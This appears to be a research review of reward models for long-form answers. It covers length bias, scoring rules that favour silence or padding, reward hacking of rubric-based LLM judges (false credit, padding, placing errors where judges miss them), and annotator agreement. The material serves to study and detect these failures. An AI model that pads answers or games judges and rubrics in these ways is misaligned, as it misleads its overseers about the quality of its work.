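Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, on three kinds of preference data: WebGPT's comparisons, Stack Exchange votes, and machine-labelled conversations from the RLCD dataset. On WebGPT's questions, the average answer length grew from 100 tokens to 230. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the original model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model added discomfort, safety, personal choice, medical conditions and medication.

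The team sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. If training improved the content, answers of the same length should score higher than before. On WebGPT's questions, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% for the conversations and 53% for Stack Exchange, where the answers were already near the length limit before training.

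The 2% figure is shaky because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bands contained answers from both before and after. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and raised the share of the gain not explained by length to 15%, so length still accounts for most of the gain.

The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that takes no account of content:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

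With the target L at 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 156 scores 1. A comparison method had the original model write eight answers and kept the longest. The table shows how often simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, preferred each method's answers to the original model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
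| Length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The reward models did no better overall than the formula, but the last row shows that length alone did not win the comparisons. On WebGPT's questions, the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than they won, while the formula's answers averaged 118 and won. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains this, because repetitive filler would have taken the policy far from the original model, and writing more descriptively was the way to reach the target length with the smallest penalty.

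The reward models learned to favour length from data in which labellers chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one. Always choosing the longer answer predicts the labellers' choice on 55.7% of WebGPT's pairs. The reward model was right on 61.5%, but among eight answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Its predictions remained uncertain on most training pairs, and its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including the wrong ones. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate. The 175-billion-parameter WebGPT system may have learned more, though its reward model could also be overoptimised.

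When the team trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and reinforcement learning against it did not lengthen answers. The outputs eventually looked strange, so the policy had probably learned other shortcuts.

### Correcting for length

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the preference for length at several stages, but no correction worked on all three datasets. A length penalty stopped training from raising the reward at all on two of them. Rescaling the rewards during training cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers were preferred almost as often, but it made the conversations clearly worse.

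The team also balanced the training pairs so that the longer answer was preferred no more often than the shorter one. DeepSeek later balanced lengths in its helpfulness data for the same reason. On Stack Exchange, balancing made answers shorter than the original model's, and simulated annotators preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time. But on WebGPT's data, the reward model learned almost nothing once it couldn't rely on length, and its accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

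A more promising correction added training pairs in which the worse answer was written for a different question. On WebGPT's data, this halved the reward model's correlation with length and slightly raised its accuracy. The resulting policy's answers averaged 139 tokens and were preferred about as often as the longer ones. Rosset and colleagues used similar pairs to teach their reward models relevance, which may also have made the models rely less on length.

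LLM judges also need correcting for length bias. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge its own answers. Prompting it for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. But an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original. The judge apparently rewarded added information, and longer answers usually contain more of it.

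Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. An earlier correction, by Dubois and colleagues, fits a regression to the judge's choices and removes the part that length predicts. Both methods make it harder to win by padding, but neither separates padding from necessary detail, so an explanation that is longer because it covers an important exception loses some of the credit it deserves. Both methods also correct the test rather than the reward, so a policy may still learn to pad during training.

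Yu and colleagues limit length during training by giving zero reward to any response over a fixed maximum. This prevents excessively long answers, but the policy can still pad responses up to the limit.

### When accuracy rewards shorten answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two models with five rewards to see how each reward affected what the models said and left out. The models were Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Half of the 4,000 training prompts were questions about a supplied document, and half were open questions from real users.

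The rewards combine four quantities. G is 1 if an LLM judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer and 0 otherwise. F is the number of supported sentences. P is 1 if a judge, ignoring factuality, prefers the answer to the original model's. C measures how much of a rubric the answer covers.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a rubric for every question, and a third model merged the drafts into a list of at most 25 points, marking each as required or optional. C is 0.8 times the share of required points an answer covers, plus at most 0.2 for optional points if the answer covers every required one. An answer with three of four required points therefore scores 0.6, even if it includes every optional point.

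| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Support | G |
| Support, detail and preference | G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1P |
| Support and coverage | 0.5G + 0.5C |
| Support, coverage and preference | 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P |
| Coverage | C |

The second reward adapts Chen and colleagues' formula but replaces their precision term with the stricter G. The team averaged the first three measures below over four factuality tests. CL-bench is a separate test that grades tasks with checklists, and the creative-writing score is the share of comparisons won against another model. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

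| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
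| Coverage | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |

And for the DeepSeek-derived model:

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Support | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Support, detail and preference | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
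| Support and coverage | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Coverage | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

With the support reward alone, the DeepSeek-derived model wrote fewer than half as many factual sentences and covered less than half as much of the rubric. The table understates the problem because, in early runs, this model's answers shrank so sharply within a few training steps that the team added a penalty for answers too short to judge.

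Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. Qwen wrote more than twice as many factual sentences, but its coverage rose by less than 9 points and fully supported answers fell by more than half. Much of the extra text was therefore unsupported or irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues favour the reward that combines support, coverage and preference, because only that one improved support, CL-bench and creative writing in both models. Some improvements were small, such as one point on CL-bench for Qwen. For factual explanations, the DeepSeek-derived model did better with just support and coverage. It gave almost as many fully supported answers as it did with the support reward alone, and covered nearly three times as much of the rubric. Adding the preference term lowered its support by 12 points.

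The tests may overstate how well the coverage rewards work. The team used the same kind of rubric for training and for measuring coverage, and CL-bench also uses checklists. GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing and may have favoured longer pieces. When Qwen had to write biographies from memory, the share of fully supported answers fell from about 10% to below 1% under all five rewards, a failure that the averages obscure.

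### Why penalties favour silence and credit favours padding

Suppose a model could make five relevant claims, with independent chances of 99%, 95%, 90%, 70% and 40% of being true. It makes the surest claims first. The table shows the expected reward under four scoring rules, with each rule's highest value in bold.

| Claims made | −1 per false claim | +1 per true claim | +1 if true, −4 if false | 1 if nothing is false, otherwise 0 |
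|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **1.00** |
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | −0.06 | 1.94 | 1.70 | 0.94 |
| 3 | −0.16 | 2.84 | **2.20** | 0.85 |
| 4 | −0.46 | 3.54 | 1.70 | 0.59 |
| 5 | −1.06 | **3.94** | −0.30 | 0.24 |

If a reward only subtracts points for errors, a model scores best by giving an empty answer, since every claim carries some risk. It can exploit a reward that only adds points for content by making every claim it can, even those that are probably false. When a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 4, a claim with probability p of being true is worth making only if p − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 80%. A larger penalty raises this threshold.

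The last column is the support reward, G. An empty answer already earns the maximum, and each claim can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, even though G looks like a bonus for good answers. A harmlessness reward treats refusal the same way. The tendency to say little therefore comes from how a reward treats errors and omissions, not from whether it concerns safety or helpfulness.

Factual precision also rewards short answers, falling from 0.99 for one claim to 0.79 for five. Chen and colleagues add 1 to the denominator, so their version peaks at three claims, with a score of 0.71. This may be why their model's answers lost only a few claims when they trained it on precision alone.

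Even when a reward combines credit and penalties, the policy can pad its answer with safe trivia. Under the third rule, a claim with a 99% chance of being true earns 0.95 even if it has nothing to do with the question. A rubric limits this by giving credit only for listed points. But if nothing else in the reward counts against extra text, the policy can still keep adding text that might cover another point.

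### Gaming rubrics and judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways rubric-based rewards can fail. The judge may give credit for a criterion the answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

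At regular checkpoints, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

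Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, they gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as naming one drug when the criterion required two. In 35%, they treated an unstated point as stated. In the rest, they accepted a related idea in place of the required one. For visual tasks, Yu and colleagues guard against crediting unstated points by hiding the image from the judge, since a judge that sees it may fill in what the response left out.

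A stronger judge did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. When the three checkers applied the rubric, they preferred answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. LLM judges often favour longer answers, so the checkers' preference for the shorter originals is more convincing.

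The way the rubrics were weighted may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. They did not train with rebalanced rubrics, so they have shown only a correlation between the weights and the decline. HealthBench has a milder imbalance, with 76% of its weight on content that should be present, and the HealthBench gains in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments may partly reflect that imbalance.

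Developers can look for signs of reward hacking during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one, and treats a widening gap between their scores as reward hacking. A training judge that always scores slightly too high doesn't trigger a false alarm, because a constant error doesn't widen the gap. But if both judges overrate long answers, their scores can rise together while quality falls.

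Mahmoud and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to detect gaps in the rubric.

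In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy begins to exploit each one and to test whether an automated agent can detect that point from the training logs.

Other methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to particular criteria, but it cannot make up for criteria missing from the original rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning starts.

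## How reliably people and reward models judge long answers

To detect reward hacking, a developer has to compare the reward with a more trustworthy judgment, usually a person's. But people often disagree about which of two long answers is better. This disagreement limits how much a reward model can learn from their choices and how precisely anyone can test it.

### Why word overlap fails

Researchers once avoided human judgment by comparing generated answers with reference answers. The usual measure for long answers, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. But a question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers that share few words.

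Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that came first on a public leaderboard for ELI5 questions, then showed how little the ranking meant:

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system that looks up passages | 16.1 |
| A random answer from the training data | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
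| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The team's system | 24.4 |

Answers that just copied the question scored higher on ROUGE-L than those from both earlier systems. The team's system outscored the human answers, but volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. A policy trained to maximise ROUGE-L could therefore score well without answering the question.

The system was supposed to answer each question using Wikipedia passages it had looked up. When Krishna and colleagues replaced these with random passages, ROUGE-L fell by only 0.2 and volunteers had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. At least 81% of the test questions also appeared in the training data in different words, which probably let the system answer without the passages.

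Human judgment was more informative than ROUGE-L but hard to obtain. The volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, said they often knew too little about a subject to judge whether an answer was correct. Judging each pair took about two minutes, and partly correct answers were especially difficult.

### What experts disagree about

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history. Each expert read questions from Reddit, chose the better of two answers to each, and explained each choice in a paragraph. Of the 140 pairs of answers, 75 contained a GPT-3 answer and a popular human answer, and 65 contained two human answers, one with more upvotes. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and their 260 judgments cost $845.

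In the four fields with more than one expert, chance-corrected agreement was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics. The raw rate at which two experts chose the same answer was about 80%.

Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what experts value, not to mistakes. One expert may prefer the more complete answer and another the one that is easier to follow, and more expertise would not settle that kind of disagreement.

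Expertise did seem to change what people noticed. The team compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from WebGPT's labellers. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their explanations, and the labellers in 20 of theirs. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the labellers'. The labellers more often relied on conciseness or specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the subject. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

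One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. An expert preferred an answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes over one that gave a single theory, and noted that both left out genetics.

However, the two groups judged different questions. The experts' instructions also asked them to comment on factual errors and missing points, and their explanations averaged 174 words, compared with 46 for the labellers. Some of the difference may therefore come from the instructions.

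When comparing two human-written answers, the experts preferred the one with more upvotes only 62% of the time, so votes are a weak substitute for expert opinion. They also preferred GPT-3's answers to popular human ones 62% of the time, though the rate ranged from 24% in history to 90% in economics and law.

### How well automatic scores matched people

Xu and colleagues then tested 12 automatic metrics on the experts' choices and on comparisons from two earlier projects. The table shows how often some of them picked the answer that people preferred:

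| Method | Experts' choices | WebGPT, two model answers | Krishna and colleagues, human against model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer answer | 68% | 57% | 61% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 53% | 43% |
| RankGen, which scores how well an answer fits the question | 60% | 52% | 63% |
| Longformer, trained on WebGPT's comparisons | 67% | 59% | 60% |
| GPT-3, trained on WebGPT's comparisons | 69% | 59% | 60% |
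| Another person | 80% | 73% | Not measured |

The Longformer is a small reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the GPT-3 version learned to choose between two answers directly. Neither predicted the experts' choices clearly better than picking the longer answer did. In the last column, always choosing the human answer would have been right 81% of the time, much more often than any metric was.

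Automatic metrics and reward models can be more accurate on a single quality than on overall preference. QAFactEval, which checks a text against source documents, agreed with people about which of two WebGPT answers was more factual in 69% of comparisons, but it agreed with their overall preference in only 54%. Fine-Grained RLHF's completeness model was likewise more accurate than its model of overall preference. Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the overall score with separate judgments of qualities such as accuracy and completeness.

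### Whether people agree more about harm

Published agreement rates are not consistently higher for whether an answer is harmful than for whether it is good, even though a threat is easy to recognise.

Raw rates can mislead because people sometimes agree by luck. The usual correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In BeaverTails, workers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe. They labelled about 45% of the answers safe, and two workers labelling at random in those proportions would agree 51% of the time, so κ is about 0.63. When comparing two answers, workers agreed 61% of the time on which was less harmful and 62% of the time on which was more helpful. Chance agreement for these comparisons is 50%, so κ is only 0.22 for harmlessness and 0.25 for helpfulness.

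Four other projects measured agreement about harm. *Code Red!* (2025) examined language models' responses to programming requests, some of them harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) had two people and a language model label the same 1,050 prompts and responses. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected labels for prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. Chehbouni and colleagues relabelled 400 replies from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

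| Judgment | Judges | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How harmful is this programming response? | Three researchers | 0.95 |
| Is this exchange harmful? | Two people and a language model | 0.87 |
| Is this answer safe? (BeaverTails) | Crowdworkers | About 0.63 |
| Is this borderline prompt harmful? | Human annotators | 0.55 |
| Is this reply harmful, unhelpful or acceptable? | Researchers | 0.50 |
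| Which long answer is better? | Experts | 0.40 to 0.65 |
| Which long answer is better? (WebGPT) | Trained labellers | About 0.46 |
| Which answer is more helpful? (BeaverTails) | Crowdworkers | About 0.25 |
| Which answer is less harmful? (BeaverTails) | Crowdworkers | About 0.22 |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because the projects used different versions of the correction and different material. BeaverTails' answers, for example, averaged 61 words. Still, agreement is generally higher for yes-or-no verdicts on harm than for comparisons, and comparisons of harm have the lowest agreement in the table. Agreement on comparisons of long answers is not unusually low.

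Preparation probably matters too. The three researchers behind the highest figure discussed their definitions and chose examples before they started. The 0.87 overstates agreement because it assumes that two people would agree by chance 50% of the time, when the rate would be higher because nearly all the exchanges were harmless. Allowing for how rarely anyone chose "harmful" lowers it to about 0.7. One person marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other marked 103, so they disagreed on at least 58 of the 161.

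In Chehbouni and colleagues' second round, many individual labels changed, but the changes largely cancelled out, so the overall share of harmful replies hardly moved. The changes still matter for a reward model because it is trained on the individual labels.

Majority voting does not necessarily correct for inconsistent annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed harm ratings from annotators who varied in consistency. With few annotators per prompt, dropping the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated harm 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen annotators in advance.

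In *Safe RLHF*, workers' labels were more reliable when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference. Researchers checked a tenth of the separate labels and agreed with at least 90% of those they checked. Agreement was below 80% for overall preferences.

The models trained on the separate labels had a pattern of accuracy similar to people's. With data from all three rounds, the helpfulness model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly, and the cost model ranked 70% correctly by harm. The cost model was 86% accurate at deciding whether a single answer was safe. Judging the safety of one answer was again easier than comparing two, and comparing harm was no easier than comparing helpfulness.

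### A million votes and nine features

Jahan and colleagues assembled LFQA-HP-1M, a collection of 1.3 million preference pairs for long-form answers. Most of it comes from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The rest comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and from the long-form comparisons that Xu and colleagues used. The collection is much larger than earlier ones mainly because it reuses votes, so it also has all their weaknesses.

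Llama-4, a language model, selected the prompts that met the team's strict definition of a long-form question. In a test on 100 difficult prompts, 92% of those it selected were long-form questions, but it found only 59% of the long-form questions in the sample.

The team then scored answers on nine features and trained a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers in each pair:

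P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₉d₉)

Here dᵢ is A's score on feature i minus B's, and wᵢ is the learned weight on that difference. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum in place of a neural network.

| Feature | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Logical organisation | 0.59 |
| Completeness | Whether the answer covers everything asked | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | Information without repetition | 0.17 |
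| Use of examples | Whether a concrete example supports the explanation | 0.12 |
| Fluency | Clear expression | 0.09 |
| Factuality | Accuracy of checkable claims | 0.05 |
| Specificity | Precision and depth | 0.04 |
| Grammar | Correct, formal writing | −0.04 |
| Relevance | Whether the answer addresses the question | −0.31 |

Coherence and completeness matter most to voters, while factual accuracy hardly matters. On the 1-to-5 scales the team describes, an answer with a one-point lead in coherence has a 64% chance of being preferred, all else equal. A four-point lead in factuality, the largest possible, raises the chance only to 55%. Voters may not have checked the facts, or the automatic fact-checker may have measured accuracy poorly. In either case, training a reward model on these votes would do little to make it favor accurate answers.

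Relevance can get a negative weight even if people prefer relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long, overly detailed answers score well on relevance but lose votes. The features also overlap, since an answer that covers everything asked is usually relevant, and regression can give one of them a misleading sign.

The linear model matched people's choices almost as often as language models that received no training on the data:

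| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with definitions of the nine features | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 68.4% |
| Linear model | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |
| ModernBERT, a small language model trained on the pairs | 66.4% |

The differences among the top five are small enough to be due to chance. The linear model also relies on language models for most of its important feature scores, including coherence and completeness. Its advantage is that anyone can inspect how it combines those scores. No judge reached 70%, and disagreement among the voters probably accounts for some of the errors.

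The language models were sometimes inconsistent, preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4o did this in 4.7% of tests, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini in 15.3%. The linear model cannot do this if it gives each answer a fixed score. Swapping the order of the answers lowered Gemini's and Llama-4's accuracy by about 2 points but had little effect on GPT-4o. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer 59% of the time.

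Jahan and colleagues also changed individual letters in important words, which reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11% of its original value. Replacing words with synonyms reduced it by less than 3%. They assume that neither change affects an answer's quality, though a human reader might also mark down an answer full of misspellings.

### Reward models on a test of long answers

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 reward models and LLM judges on five tasks: answering questions, answering from supplied passages, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. They report 1,816 items in total, although the counts for the five tasks add up to about 1,580. Every answer has at least 200 tokens, and the preferred answers to the open questions average 1,463 tokens.

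For the first four tasks, a model has to rank one good answer above three worse ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. For reasoning, it only has to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The table shows three of the leaders and two other models:

| Model | Overall | Questions | Supplied passages | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 74.9% | 87.5% | 57.3% | 72.8% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
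| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 58.0% | 70.6% | 80.5% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 71.5% | 85.9% | 57.7% | 74.9% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 46.5% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.9% | 73.1% |

Question answering was the weakest task for most models. Of the 22 models in the published ranking, 20 scored between 46% and 61% on it. The other two, a pair of related Skywork models, scored above 85% on questions but lowest of all on answers from supplied passages. Huang and colleagues do not explain this. The Skywork models' training data may have resembled the test questions, or their preferences may happen to match the labels.

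Language models produced most of the labels. For every task except reasoning, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and graded the answers against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the chosen answer was better than each of the other three. A high score therefore shows that a reward model agrees with this procedure, not necessarily with people.

GPT-4o's results suggest that the labels depend heavily on the procedure. The model graded the answers to create the question-answering labels, but when it later picked the best of the four directly, it matched those labels only 46.5% of the time. The preferred answers to questions were also 44% longer on average than the rejected ones. The extra length may reflect useful detail, as Huang and colleagues argue, but may also reflect the preference for length that LLM judges often have.

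The evidence that reward models have a particular weakness in question answering is stronger than the evidence that they have a general weakness on long text. The team concludes that reward models do much worse on long answers than on ordinary ones. One model, INF-ORM, scored 72.7% on the long-answer test and 95.1% on the original RewardBench, but the original uses pairs, so guessing succeeds half the time. RewardBench 2 is a fairer comparison because it mostly asks models to pick one answer from four. INF-ORM scored 76.5% on it, and the 22 models averaged only about 1.5 points lower on long answers than on RewardBench 2.

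A judge's score also depends on how it gives its verdict. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 60.9% to 41.1% when it had to grade each answer separately instead of choosing among them. It often gave several answers the same grade, and the test counted a tie as an error. Reward models that output a precise number rarely produce ties.

### Finding one error in thousands of words

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the location of an error affects a judge's chance of catching it. They had Gemini 2.5 answer each of 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two versions of each answer, one with a false statement or harmful phrase and the other with a similar but true or harmless passage in the same place. A judge passed if it preferred the clean version.

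GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the surrounding text, and the harmful phrases came from a prepared list. Longer answers had more insertion points, from one in the shortest to eight in the longest. This gave 36 pairs per prompt for each kind of error, or 7,200 in all.

The team tested GPT-4o and an older Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o did well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally did worse on longer ones. It most often missed errors in the middle, a weakness that language models also have when they search long documents. Skywork's accuracy depended much less on length, but it caught errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on pairs that share a prompt and differ only later in the text.

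A policy trained against a judge with these weaknesses could learn to avoid errors only where the judge is likely to detect them. With the Skywork model, a false claim in the opening paragraph would be less likely to lower the reward than the same claim in the conclusion.

The team charts false and harmful insertions separately, but in its discussion it describes the same patterns for both and does not compare their detection rates. The experiment therefore does not show that either judge was better at finding harm than falsehood. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because a stock harmful phrase may stand out more than a false statement written to fit its context.

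Judges can also fail because the source material is long. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a document and two responses. The best judge was almost perfect when the document had fewer than 1,000 tokens, but all four judges fell below 50% accuracy at 4,000 tokens. They often ignored the document or failed to give a verdict in the required format, which helps explain why they did worse than guessing.

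In a broader version of the test, neither safety nor question answering was consistently easier for the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 65% of long-document questions and 38% of safety items, while Qwen2.5-72B was right on 56% and 74%. Automatic metrics, including ROUGE-L for summaries, determined which choices counted as correct for some items, so these scores may understate how well the judges agree with people.

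### What reward models recognise internally

A reward model may detect a problem but give it little weight in the final score. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Probing Preference Representations*. They kept a reward model fixed and trained a small classifier to predict separate labels for harmlessness, helpfulness and correctness from the internal representation the model uses to calculate its score.

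| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, not trained as a reward model | 80.4% | 66.3% | 69.4% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5% | 74.5% | 72.6% |

Harmlessness was easier to predict than correctness for 13 of the 16 models, including several ordinary language models. Much of the information about harm was therefore present before any reward training. But the harmlessness labels came from a different dataset than the helpfulness and correctness labels, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

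UltraRM, the clearest exception, did well on helpfulness and correctness but scored close to chance on harmlessness, where an ordinary 13-billion-parameter chat model scored 78.1%. A reward model that learns to judge helpfulness does not necessarily retain the ability to detect harm, even if harm is usually easier to detect.

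## Why long-form question answering had fewer reward-model studies

In 2023, Rosset and colleagues wrote that many studies had examined reward models for safety and toxicity, but fewer had done so for long-form question answering. They cited five papers for the first group and two for the second, and did not explain the difference. They also said that researchers rarely release reward models or study them as closely as the language models they train.

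### Checking the seven citations

Six of the seven papers have appeared in earlier sections. The other is *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), a second paper led by Ganguli, which tests whether trained assistants can avoid stereotypes and discrimination when told to.

| Paper | Cited for | Trained its own reward model? | What the reward judged |
|---|---|---|---|
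| Bai and colleagues | Safety | Yes | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Safety | Shared with Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Faal and colleagues | Safety | Yes | Toxicity |
| Korbak and colleagues | Safety | No | Toxicity, personal data and code style |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2023 | Safety | No, it studied trained policies | Not applicable |
| Nakano and colleagues | Long answers | Yes | Overall quality of answers with references |
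| Glaese and colleagues | Long answers | Yes, two | Overall preference, and 23 rules |

In the five safety papers, only Faal and colleagues trained a reward model for safety alone. In their 2022 red-teaming paper, Ganguli and colleagues used the preference models that Bai and colleagues had described earlier that year. They explain in a footnote that these models predict both helpfulness and harmlessness, but that they call them harmlessness models for simplicity.

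Korbak and colleagues used existing tools for all three of their tasks. Detoxify scored toxicity, and Scrubadub detected personal data such as email addresses and phone numbers. For the third task, which was unrelated to safety, another tool counted violations of the style guide for Python code.

The long-form group is also mixed. Rosset and colleagues cite Sparrow as work on long answers, but later in the same paper they describe its rules as mostly about toxicity and safety. Sparrow was also a conversational system that did not specialise in full explanations, so under a strict definition only WebGPT belongs in this group.

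The result therefore depends on how the papers are counted. The first row of the table below gives the original counts of five and two. The other rows include only papers that trained their own reward model, and count each paper under every subject its reward covered.

| What counts | Safety | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The seven papers as Rosset and colleagues sorted them | 5 | 2 |
| Those that trained their own reward model | 3 | 2 |
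| The same, with general helpfulness counted as long answers | 3 | 3 |
| The second row, plus reward models cited elsewhere in the paper | 4 | 5 |
| The fourth row, with summarisation counted as long answers | 4 | 8 |

The fourth row adds Constitutional AI to the safety side, and GopherCite, Fine-Grained RLHF and StackLlama, Hugging Face's model for answering Stack Exchange questions, to the long-form side. Rosset and colleagues cite all of these, but for other purposes. The last row adds the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, along with two earlier projects. Some of these choices are debatable. For example, the paper also cites chatbots such as LaMDA, which had safety classifiers, and including them would raise the number in the first column again.

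Counting general helpfulness as long-form is the most doubtful choice. Bai and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens (roughly 95 English words) in most of their reinforcement learning experiments, and to 32 tokens in some. Their reward models scored replies for usefulness but seldom scored long explanations for completeness.

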